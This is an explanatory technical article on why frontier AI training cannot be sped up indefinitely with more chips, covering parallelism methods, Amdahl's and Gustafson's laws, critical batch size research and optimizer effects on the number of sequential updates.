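# Sequential bottlenecks in frontier AI training and the limits of parallel compute

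## Which parts of training run in parallel, and what Amdahl's law says about the rest

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that begin as random values and are adjusted during training. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train for weeks on thousands of specialised chips. Developers can shorten training by adding chips, and for much of the work the speedup is almost proportional to the number of chips. But training also includes sequential steps, which cannot start until an earlier step has finished, and extra chips do not shorten a chain of these steps. The wall-clock time of a run, meaning the elapsed time from start to finish, therefore depends on how much of the work is sequential and how much can be split across chips.

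### The stages of training

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one training run. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. It has 501 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them to process any one piece of text.

Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict text, which is split into tokens (words or fragments of words). Beam's vocabulary holds about 152,000 of them. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific material, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. It then continued the same kind of training on selected data for 69 hours and then another 25, largely to get the model used to very long documents. Developers call this midtraining. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled format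 for answering a user or calling a tool.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format by training it on worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as well-formed answers and correct tool calls. For Beam this phase was short, and the examples were outputs of an earlier version of the same model, filtered for correctness.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks whose results a program or another model can score, such as a math problem with a known answer or a software bug whose fix must pass tests. One complete attempt, including the model's written reasoning and tool use, is called a rollout. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Reflection ran this stage for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, with about 110,000 rollouts in progress at once.

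Each stage produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training, which the next stage starts from. A checkpoint for restarting an interrupted run also holds other data, including running statistics for the training procedure and the position in the training data. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) gave the size of one as 232 gigabytes for a model with 20 billion weights. Evaluation scores checkpoints both during and after training. Reflection tested checkpoints throughout the RL run on a fixed set of benchmarks whose tasks it had kept out of the RL data. People use the scores to decide whether to continue, what to train on next and which checkpoint to keep.

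Training stages don't all have to run one after another. After midtraining, Reflection trained two models separately, one for long practical tasks and one for safety and general conduct, each with its own fine-tuning and RL. It then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and is trained to bring its predictions closer to its teachers'. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes a similar approach with a set of specialist models.

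Two such branches can train at the same time if there are chips for both, but merging cannot begin until the slower one finishes. If one branch takes 28 days and the other takes 10, halving the shorter one does not shorten the job. The job's shortest possible wall-clock time is set by its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. Here that is the 28-day branch plus everything that must come before and after it.

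### One update, and four ways to divide it

The basic unit of each training stage is the update, also called a gradient step or training step, which changes the model's weights once. In pretraining, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its prediction at every position with the token that actually follows. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each weight would reduce the error. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly. The next update starts from the new weights.

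The batch size is the amount of data used for each update, measured in tokens for pretraining and in rollouts for RL. Beam's opening phase used 178.53 billion tokens over 3,547 updates, or about 50 million tokens per update (3,072 sequences of 16,384 tokens each). If Reflection kept that batch size throughout, the 23.8 trillion tokens required about 473,000 sequential updates.

Engineers have four main ways of spreading an update over many chips.

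In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups pool their gradients before updating the weights, so the copies stay identical.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across several chips, which compute the layer together. The chips must exchange partial results before the next layer can begin.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into consecutive blocks and gives each block to different chips. The batch passes through in small portions, which keeps most of the chips busy at once.

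Mixture-of-experts models have layers that contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, which send each token to the chips that hold its experts.

Large runs combine these methods. One reason Beam needed to is that its batch held half as many sequences as there were chips, so assigning one whole sequence to each chip would have left 3,072 chips idle. Most of Beam's layers also have 256 experts, with eight active for each token, so there were many experts to split across chips through expert parallelism.

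Parallelization methods differ in how much waiting they introduce. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, identifies which operations lie on the critical path. In data parallelism, the exchange of gradients is off the critical path because chips can send the gradients for one layer while they calculate those for another. Tensor parallelism lets more chips work on one layer, but its exchange is on the critical path, so chips must pause in every layer for the result that the next calculation needs.

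None of the four divides the sequence of updates itself. This is clearest in pipeline parallelism, where the chips holding the last layers are idle as a batch enters, and those holding the first layers are idle as it drains out. The next batch can't be fed in early to fill these gaps because the chips must first combine the gradients and update the model, according to *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, a set of study cards by Dwarkesh, a podcaster who covers AI. A gradient gives the slope of the error only at the current weights. Even a small change to the weights changes the slope, so computing a thousand gradients from the same starting point is not equivalent to taking a thousand steps.

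### Both pretraining and reinforcement learning contain chains

The common shorthand that pretraining is parallel and RL is sequential is only half right for estimating how long a training run must take. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) includes a table that makes a similar division, listing RL as a serial algorithm and imitation learning, which includes copying human text, as a parallel one.

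In pretraining, the whole text exists beforehand, so the model can predict the 500th token without waiting for its own prediction of the 499th, because the true 499th token is already there to read. Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, can therefore process every token of a batch at once. When generating text, as Liu and colleagues note, the same network is limited to one token at a time, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A rollout of 50,000 generated tokens ordinarily requires 50,000 passes through the model in a row, and any tool calls add the time the tools take to respond.

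There is reason to expect that models will keep needing long rollouts for difficult problems, even with better engineering. Liu and colleagues compare an easy Sudoku, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently, with a hard one, where each blank depends on a long line of reasoning about the others. Extra processors help with the easy puzzle, but the hard one, in its general form, needs more consecutive steps. Their argument rests on a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the general case, so particular instances may still have shortcuts.

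The shorthand is wrong about updates. Pretraining and RL both make their updates one after another, hundreds of thousands of them in the case of Beam's pretraining. Each RL update still involves a good deal of parallel work, because rollouts can run side by side and the update processes all the tokens of a finished rollout together, much as pretraining does.

| Stage | What can run at the same time | What must run in order |
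|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning | All tokens of a batch | The layers within an update; one update after another |
| Reinforcement learning | Many rollouts; all tokens of finished rollouts during an update | The tokens and tool calls of each rollout; one update after another |
| Evaluation | All test tasks, and repeated attempts at each | The tokens and tool calls of each attempt |

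Throughput is the amount of work a system finishes per unit of time, and latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Reflection's system processed more than 80 million rollouts in about four weeks, or more than thirty per second, but the median rollout still took about 12 minutes. Doubling the number of chips could double the throughput without reducing the latency.

Developers usually measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, such as multiplications. Liu and colleagues object that this total doesn't distinguish width from depth. Two jobs with equal FLOP can have very different minimum durations if one is a million short independent tasks and the other is a single long chain of dependent steps.

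### Amdahl's law

The standard answer to how much extra chips help a job that is partly parallel and partly sequential goes back to Amdahl (1967), a short paper without equations. Amdahl, an IBM computer designer, doubted that machines with many processors would deliver what their advocates promised. About 40 percent of the instructions executed by programs of the time were "housekeeping", the management of data, which appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought a specialised system might halve that share, but very probably couldn't cut it to a third. On that basis, housekeeping alone would limit any parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

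The formula that now bears Amdahl's name takes a few lines to derive. Fix a job, and let its time on one chip be 1. Suppose a share p of that time goes to work that divides perfectly among chips, and the remaining share, 1 − p, to work that does not divide at all. On N chips the divisible part takes p/N, while the rest still takes 1 − p. Speed-up is the old wall-clock time divided by the new wall-clock time for the same result, so

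speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If p = 0.8 and N = 10, the sequential part takes 0.2 of the original time and the parallel part takes 0.8/10 = 0.08. The total is 0.28, so ten times the chips make the job 1/0.28, or about 3.6, times as fast. A hundred times the chips make it 4.8 times as fast, and a thousand times the chips make it 4.98 times as fast. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), here 5, which no number of chips can exceed. The 20 percent sequential share in this example is also the lower end of Amdahl's original range, half of 40 percent.

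Nobody trains a frontier model on one chip, so in practice the formula has to start from the existing cluster. N becomes the multiple of the chips already in use, and p the share of current wall-clock time that would shrink in proportion with more chips. The value of p therefore depends on the cluster as well as the job. In the example, sequential work took 20 percent of the time at the start. After the tenfold expansion it takes 71 percent (0.2 out of 0.28), and a second tenfold expansion speeds up training by a further factor of only 1.35. An estimate that "80 percent of training is parallel" is of little use without the number of chips at which it was measured.

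Amdahl argued that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves at nearly the same rate. For AI training, this means a faster chip or a faster link between chips can be worth more than its FLOP rating suggests, because it shortens every step in the sequence, whereas another thousand of the old chips only add capacity to the parts that already run in parallel.

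### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, using a machine with 1,024 processors, got results that seemed to contradict Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on three physics applications with serial shares between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. For those shares and 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200.

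The explanation is that the Sandia team had not run a fixed job on more processors. Outside academic exercises, Gustafson argued, hardly anyone does. People with a bigger machine run a bigger problem, for instance a simulation on a finer grid, and choose its size so that it finishes in a tolerable time. It is then more realistic to hold the run time constant and let the job grow. Let s′ be the sequential share of time on the parallel machine and p′ = 1 − s′ the parallel share. One processor would need s′ + p′N to do the same work, so

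scaled speed-up = s′ + p′N = N + (1 − N)s′

With s′ = 0.2 and N = 10 the result is 8.2, where Amdahl's formula gave 3.6.

The two formulas are consistent, but Amdahl's uses the sequential share of time on a single processor, while Gustafson's uses the share on the parallel run. A job that spends 20 percent of its time on sequential work with ten processors would take 8.2 times as long on one processor, and the sequential work would be 2.4 percent of that time. Putting 2.4 percent into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 8.2. Amdahl's law applies to a developer who wants the same model sooner, and Gustafson's to one who wants a better model in the same time. Most expansions of AI clusters have been at least partly for the second purpose.

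Gustafson's optimistic result, however, assumes that the sequential part does not grow with the job, which is only partly true of training. Gustafson had in mind things like loading the program, which takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one. Similarly, a developer can make each layer wider or run more rollouts per update without adding consecutive steps. But a developer can also enlarge the job with more updates, more layers or longer rollouts, all of which do add consecutive steps. (Simulations have the same problem, because one of the quantities Gustafson lists as adjustable is the number of time steps, which also have to run one after another.) Ten times the chips will therefore support ten times the width in about the same time, but not ten times as many updates.

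Reflection found that Beam's scores kept improving as RL compute increased, with no sign of a plateau. Those scores come from successive points in one run, so the additional compute went into more updates. They show what a longer run achieved, but not whether the same compute would have done as much in fewer, larger updates. A developer with more chips and no more time would need those larger updates to work as well.

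### Why the sequential share does not stay fixed

Amdahl's formula treats p, the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, as a constant. For training, this is a first approximation, good enough to rule out large errors but not much more.

The real speed-up from adding chips will tend to fall short of what Amdahl's law predicts, because more chips can also mean more waiting. The law assumes that the parallel part divides perfectly, but chips must exchange data. Dwarkesh notes that under the common variant of data parallelism in which each chip stores only a slice of the model, calculation time falls as the cluster grows but communication time does not. Breakdowns also become more frequent, and one failing computer usually stops the whole job. Foreman calculates that if each machine fails once a year, a job that uses 16,000 of them will have about 44 failures a day. Beam's pretraining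 went through 103 recoveries, with a median of 9.7 minutes to the first resumed step.

In RL, a longer task means a longer chain of tokens in each rollout, and often more time waiting for a test suite or a web page, when that rollout uses the AI chips little or not at all. But longer tasks also add tokens that additional chips can process, so the sequential share need not rise in proportion to task length. The sequential share can also change within a single run. Reflection changed the task mixture five times during Beam's RL, and the larger shifts in response length coincided with moves towards longer practical tasks. A single value of p for the whole four weeks would be an average over rather different phases.

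Amdahl's formula adds the sequential time to the parallel time, which is right only if one part must finish before the other starts. If the two can run at the same time, the job takes only as long as the longer of them. In the worked example, the sequential part takes 0.2 on its own processor, and four more chips cut the parallel part from 0.8 to 0.2, so the job reaches its full five-fold speed-up with five processors in all. Overlap doesn't raise the five-fold limit, but it lets the job reach that limit with far fewer chips. Amdahl had already allowed for this, and his estimate of five to seven holds even with the housekeeping on a separate processor.

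RL developers have gone further than ordinary overlap by loosening the dependency between generating rollouts and updating the model. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simple form of the loop, in which the system generates a batch of rollouts, scores them and then updates the model, so chips can stand idle while another part of the loop finishes. Asynchronous systems generate and update at the same time, so some rollouts come from weights that the trainer has since changed. In Beam's run, the tokens used for an update were on average five model versions behind. Unlike ordinary overlap, asynchronous training can raise the limit on speedup, but the model may learn less well from each update.

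Batch size probably matters most for pretraining. Doubling the batch puts twice the parallel work into each update and, up to a limit called the critical batch size, means a developer needs only about half as many updates to reach the same result. This turns sequential work into parallel work and raises the parallel fraction p. Developers also increase the batch size within a single run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a schedule that starts with small batches and raises them to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens for the larger of its two models. Even if every batch had been that large, the model's 33 trillion tokens would have taken about 350,000 sequential updates, and the actual number was higher because the early batches were smaller.

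## Pretraining: how many updates must follow one another

Larger batches could have reduced the number of Beam's pretraining updates from roughly 473,000, but with diminishing returns beyond the critical batch size. That size depends on how much a model can learn from a single update.

### Why larger batches help less and less

Each piece of text in a batch has its own gradient. A page of Python and a recipe, for example, would change the weights in different ways. Averaging the gradients of many pieces cancels most of these differences and gives an estimate of the true gradient, which is the gradient for all the training text. Computing the true gradient itself would mean processing the whole dataset for every update. If the pieces are independent random samples, the variance of the estimate equals the variance for a single piece divided by the batch size.

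With a very small batch, the gradient estimate is mostly noise. Two small updates in a row then achieve about as much as one update with twice the batch, and the larger batch can run in parallel. Once the batch is very large, any two random batches give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation but barely changes the update. Even a perfect gradient is reliable only near the current weights, so a step that is too long overshoots. This limits the gain from one update, however large the batch.

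McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the benefit fades. They approximated the loss, the standard measure of a model's prediction error, by a quadratic function around the current weights. They then calculated how far one update with the best possible step length would lower the loss on average, for a batch of size B:

expected improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

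B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Its full definition is tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG), where G is the true gradient, Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (its curvature), and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because H is expensive to work with, McCandlish and colleagues mostly measured a simpler version:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

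This is the total variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient, a ratio of noise to signal. The two versions are equal if the loss has the same curvature in every direction, an assumption they call unrealistic.

The improvement formula gives 9 percent of the maximum improvement for a batch one-tenth of the noise scale, 50 percent for a batch equal to it, and 91 percent for a batch ten times the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues also found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, so larger batches become useful later in a run.

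### The trade-off between updates and data

Averaging over a whole run, McCandlish and colleagues arrived at a relationship between the number of updates S and the number of examples processed E that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

Smin is the smallest number of updates that could reach that level, with unlimited data per update. Emin is the smallest amount of data that could reach it, with unlimited updates. Multiplying out the brackets gives Smin/S + Emin/E = 1. Each update processes B examples, so E = B × S, and substituting this and multiplying by S gives

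S = Smin + Emin/B

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with Smin as the sequential part and the batch size in place of the number of chips. The match is exact if developers add chips in proportion to the batch, so that each update takes the same time.

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Emin/Smin. At that batch size, the second term, Emin/B, equals Smin, so the run needs 2 × Smin updates and processes 2 × Emin examples, twice the minimum of each. For example, if the minimums for reaching a target were 10,000 updates and 100 billion tokens, the critical batch size would be 10 million tokens.

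| Batch size | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 110,000 | 110 billion |
| 10 million tokens (critical) | 20,000 | 200 billion |
| 100 million tokens | 11,000 | 1.1 trillion |

The first tenfold increase in batch size cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and requires 1.8 times as much data, while the second cuts updates by only a further factor of 1.8 and multiplies the data required by another 5.5. A developer already at the critical batch size can at best halve the number of updates, however many chips are available.

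The theory predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude in its original tests, which covered image recognition, Atari games, Dota 2 and a small language model. That accuracy is enough to explain why a batch of a million suits one task and a batch of a thousand suits another, but too rough for planning a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Measurements on language models

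In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off directly by training models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web text. Each model's target was the loss it reached on held-out text after training with a small batch (256 sequences of 512 tokens) on about 20 tokens per weight. That ratio comes from Chinchilla, an earlier study of how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. They then trained the same model with batches of up to 16,384 sequences, tuned the settings for each batch size, and counted the updates needed to reach the target.

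They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20 percent more updates than perfect scaling would require. This is much stricter than the 2018 definition, which allows 100 percent more data. In the formula above, a 20 percent overhead occurs at a batch size of one-fifth of Emin/Smin, where the run still takes six times the minimum number of updates. Two papers can therefore give critical batch sizes that differ fivefold for the same run, and a developer at the stricter limit can still shorten the run considerably by using larger batches and more data.

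The critical batch size rose from about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. But the larger models had also trained on more text, so Zhang and colleagues varied model size and data separately. The critical batch size hardly changed when they enlarged the model and held the data at about 3 billion tokens. It rose about as much as it had when both grew together when they increased the data and held the model at 302 million weights. They also give a theoretical reason for the small effect of model size. As a suitably initialised network gets wider, its training behaviour approaches a limit, so past some width a bigger model trains much like a smaller one.

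In their fitted law, the critical batch size grows as the amount of data to the power 0.47, or nearly its square root. Ten times the data therefore allows a batch about three times as large, and the run needs about 3.4 times as many consecutive updates. So Gustafson's assumption that the sequential part stays fixed as the job grows fails for pretraining on more text. It holds fairly well for pretraining a wider model on the same text.

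Zhang and colleagues also estimated the floor. Their counts fit S = a + b/B, which is the 2018 formula with different symbols. The floor, a, rose from 1,294 updates for the smallest model to 3,897 for the largest. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports a minimum number of updates for each level of loss, in models that generate text by filling in or correcting many tokens at once instead of predicting one token after another.

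*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) shows that the formula fails under a common schedule for the learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the weights. The rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. The formula implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach the same loss, but during the constant phase the loss curves for different batch sizes cross, and after that the larger batch needs less. The crossing may reflect when the runs are compared more than how well they have learned, because noise from small batches keeps the loss up while the learning rate is high, and much of that excess disappears when the rate falls.

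### Growing the batch during training

A single critical batch size for a whole run averages over stages that differ greatly. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size at successive points in the training of the OLMo 1B and 7B models, whose training data and checkpoints the Allen Institute for AI has published.

Their method starts from a checkpoint and continues training it several times, each time with a different batch size and a learning rate scaled in proportion to the square root of the batch size. After 2 billion more tokens, they compare the losses. The critical batch size is the largest one whose loss is within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size. This takes far less compute than training a complete model for each batch size, but it assumes that losses this close after 2 billion tokens will stay close.

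In both models the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The similarity between the two models supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that model size matters little. The levelling off is harder to reconcile with their law, in which a run's critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of data. Merrill and colleagues tried to derive that law from their own curves but left the question open. The question matters for long runs because, if the critical batch size stops growing, ten times the data will need ten times the updates instead of 3.4 times.

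Merrill and colleagues also computed the noise scale, B_simple, for the same models and found it several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they had measured. For the 7B model, it didn't even follow the same pattern over time. By definition, the noise scale should be the larger of the two, because a batch of that size should already waste half of its data, whereas their test looks for a batch that does no noticeable harm. They point to the 2018 derivation's assumptions of equal curvature in every direction and plain gradient descent. Language models instead train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's change.

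Their own test may err the other way, because 2 billion tokens lower the loss very little late in a run. A batch that wasted half of those tokens might still pass with a tolerance of 0.01. Complete runs are better evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B three times, each on 608 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. Two runs kept a fixed batch size, one of 1,024 documents and the other of 4,096. The third used batch-size warmup, which starts with a small batch and enlarges it as the critical batch size grows. Its batch began at 1,024 documents, then doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion.

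| Schedule | Fewer updates than small batch | Loss after pretraining | Loss after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | – | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| Batch-size warmup | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| Large batch | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

Warmup reached a slightly lower loss than the small batch with 43 percent fewer updates. It did slightly worse on the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions, at 1.008 bits per byte against 1.000 (lower is better). Gaps this small could be chance. The large batch used 75 percent fewer updates than the small batch, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher, though it did about 2 percent worse on the benchmark questions. That is perhaps the more interesting result for a developer who wants to train quickly. The large batch was ahead of the small batch before midtraining, when the learning rate was still high, and behind afterwards, which is a reason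 to compare batch sizes only once the learning rate has come down.

### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

The minimum number of updates, Smin, also depends on the optimizer. Gradient noise limits each update when batches are small, and a better optimizer can do little about that. As batches grow, curvature becomes the limit, so an optimizer that handles curvature better makes more progress with each accurate gradient and lowers Smin.

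AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, adjusts each weight separately according to the size of its recent gradients. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. The raw change to a matrix tends to have a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon makes them all roughly equal in strength. SOAP tracks how the gradients in a matrix's rows and columns vary together and applies Adam's rule in coordinates based on those patterns.

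Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, compared Muon with AdamW at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and the proportion of extra tokens did not shrink as the batch size grew. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimizer in mixture-of-experts models, puts Muon's saving at 10 to 15 percent of tokens. That is a modest gain at a fixed batch size, and being able to raise the batch size further brings a larger one.

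In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested this on much larger models at Nvidia. They report that Muon and SOAP remained stable and kept their quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW degraded. One set of runs used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, with final batches of 25, 50 and 75 million tokens. For the two larger sizes, the batch grew from 2 million tokens during a warmup.

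Tripling the batch size with Muon lowered scores only slightly on most benchmarks. The average coding score went from 62.2 to 61.9 and the average math score from 82.5 to 81.5. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, fell further, from 58.2 with the smallest batch to 56.8 with the doubled batch and 55.6 with the tripled one, but it stayed above the 54.5 that AdamW reached with the smallest batch. A developer could therefore have switched from AdamW to Muon and tripled the batch, cutting the number of updates by nearly two-thirds, without a lower score on that test.

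In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how few updates training could need if compute were unlimited. They used the full Gauss-Newton method, which builds a quadratic approximation of the loss that includes interactions between all the weights, then moves the weights towards the approximation's minimum. On a model with 150 million weights, after a short warmup with AdamW, Gauss-Newton reached the target loss in 54 updates. SOAP needed 292, and Muon needed about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. AdamW benefited little from batches larger than 4 million tokens, and Muon and SOAP benefited little beyond 12 million, but Gauss-Newton was still improving at 40 million.

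The figure of 54 counts updates, not elapsed time. Abreu and colleagues found the minimum of each approximation by running Muon on it for many small, consecutive steps. With a batch of 240 million tokens and inner steps of about 131,000 tokens, each update contains roughly 1,800 of these steps, and the full run contains nearly 100,000. The experiment shows that very few updates can suffice if each one is good enough, but the approach will save time only if somebody finds a way to compute such updates with much less sequential work.

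### Recent large runs, and how far the small ones can guide them

Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee AI, shows how far developers have moved in practice. It has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for each token. As Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe, they pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens, mostly with Muon. Each batch held 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 101 million tokens, until the run had passed 4.9 trillion tokens. They then raised it to 16,384 sequences, about 134 million tokens. The number of updates follows by division:

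4.9 trillion / 100.7 million ≈ 48,700

12.1 trillion / 134.2 million ≈ 90,200

The total is about 139,000. Every second that an update takes therefore adds 1.6 days to the run.

Much smaller models can take more updates than this. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes Mula-7B-A1B, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens in batches of 6.3 million, or about 635,000 updates. The next table compares the batch sizes of four runs with the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues' formula, extended to each run's amount of data.

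| Model | Training tokens | Largest batch (tokens) | Updates | Critical batch by the formula (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-7B-A1B | 4 trillion | 6.3 million | 635,000 | 15 million |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 134 million | 139,000 | 29 million |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 50 million | about 473,000 | 34 million |
| DeepSeek-V4 (larger model) | 33 trillion | 94 million | over 350,000 | 40 million |

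The formula gets the order of magnitude right, which is respectable given that Trinity Large trained on about 700 times as much text as the largest model used to fit it. It should not be relied on for more precision than that. Zhang and colleagues also fitted formulas for overheads of 10 and 50 percent. A batch that requires 50 percent more data must be larger than one that requires 20 percent more, yet at 17 trillion tokens the 50 percent formula gives only 24 million tokens, compared with 29 million for 20 percent. Errors that hardly matter at a few billion tokens are large enough here to reverse the order. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more cautious use of the law, for runs of at most 152 billion tokens and with a 20 percent safety margin.

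Trinity Large's batch is more than four times the formula's limit. If the formula were right for this model, the run would have needed nearly twice as much data as a small-batch run to reach the same result. There are two reasons to think it needed less. First, the formula comes from models trained with Adam, and Muon tolerates larger batches. Second, those small models were dense, meaning that every token used all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, as Khona and colleagues point out, each expert receives only a fraction of the batch. Trinity Large sends each token to 4 of 256 experts, so an expert receives about 2 million of the batch's 134 million tokens, and experts typically hold most of a model's weights. The layers that all tokens share still process the full batch, so the second reason doesn't apply to them.

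The minimum number of updates is even less certain than the critical batch size. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.3 to 0.4, depending on the fit. Extrapolating to 17 trillion tokens gives roughly 30,000 to 60,000 updates, though 30,000 is optimistic. If that range is right, unlimited chips could have cut Trinity Large's 139,000 updates by a factor of between two and five, but the last part of the saving would have required enormous amounts of extra data. The true minimum could be lower with Muon, or higher if the critical batch size stops growing late in training, as it did in the OLMo models. Khona and colleagues' runs come closest to a direct test, but they stop at about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one twenty-fifth of the compute for Trinity Large.

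## Pretraining: how fast a single update can be

Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days for roughly 473,000 updates, or about 4 seconds per update, including time lost to breakdowns. More chips would have shortened each update, but each expansion would have saved less time than the last, because an update is itself a chain of steps that must run in order.

### What waits for what in one update

An update starts with the forward pass. The chips multiply the numbers that represent each token by the first layer's weight matrices, feed the results into the second layer, and continue through to the last layer, which produces the predictions. For any portion of text, a layer can't start until the one before it has finished, so the forward pass takes at least as many sequential steps as the model has layers.

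The backward pass follows the same chain in reverse. It takes twice as much arithmetic, because each multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. One produces the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs before its own backward computation can begin. The other produces the gradient for the layer's weights, which no other layer needs, so the chips can compute it later, when they would otherwise be idle.

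Most of the weight-gradient exchange can overlap with the backward pass. But the first layer's gradients are computed last, so no backward computation is left to overlap with their exchange. The optimizer can update the weights only after this exchange finishes, and then the next forward pass can begin.

### What each kind of parallelism adds

Splitting this work over many chips means moving data between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how much data each kind of parallelism moves in one update. Much of the traffic comes from all-reduces, which add up partial results held on different chips and give every chip the total. Each chip has to receive about two numbers for every number in the result, however many chips take part.

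| Parallelism | What chips exchange | When | How total traffic grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients of all the weights | Once per update | In proportion to the number of model copies |
| Tensor | Partial results for every token | In every layer, in both passes | With the square root of the number of chips sharing a layer, once that number is large |
| Pipeline | Each token's intermediate results | Where one block of layers ends and the next begins | In proportion to the number of these boundaries |
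| Expert | Each token's intermediate results | Between almost all layers | Levels off quickly |

Each kind of parallelism becomes less efficient as a developer relies on it more heavily. Because the number of chips is the product of all the degrees of parallelism, it is most efficient to use several kinds moderately. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, was trained with 64 copies, each split into 8 blocks of layers, with 8 chips sharing every layer, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

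Pipeline parallelism moves little data but leaves chips idle. Suppose the model is split into P blocks and the batch into m portions. The chips with the last block wait P − 1 turns for the first portion to arrive and then have m turns of work. The backward pass is the mirror image, so

idle share = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 8 blocks, chips are idle 47 percent of the time if there are 8 portions and 18 percent if there are 32. Interleaving also reduces idle time to 18 percent, but with only 8 portions. It gives each group of chips four thin slices of the model instead of one thick block, so every portion goes through the pipeline four times. Another schedule fills the gaps with weight-gradient calculations, which the chips can postpone. It removes all the idle time if there are at least 2P − 1 portions, but needs about twice as much memory as interleaving.

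Developers can't keep cutting the batch into smaller portions, because the chips must read the weights from memory again for each one.

### Why utilization falls when the batch stays the same

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. It falls when a developer spreads a fixed batch over more chips. Beam's batch gave each chip 8,192 tokens on average. With ten times as many chips, each would have had about 819.

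Smaller pieces are a problem because arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic by only a factor of four. On Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, matrices of 8-bit numbers with sides shorter than about 896 take longer to read and write than to multiply, so the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. Communication between chips causes a similar delay, because giving each chip a smaller share of the batch shortens the calculation but not the exchange of gradients.

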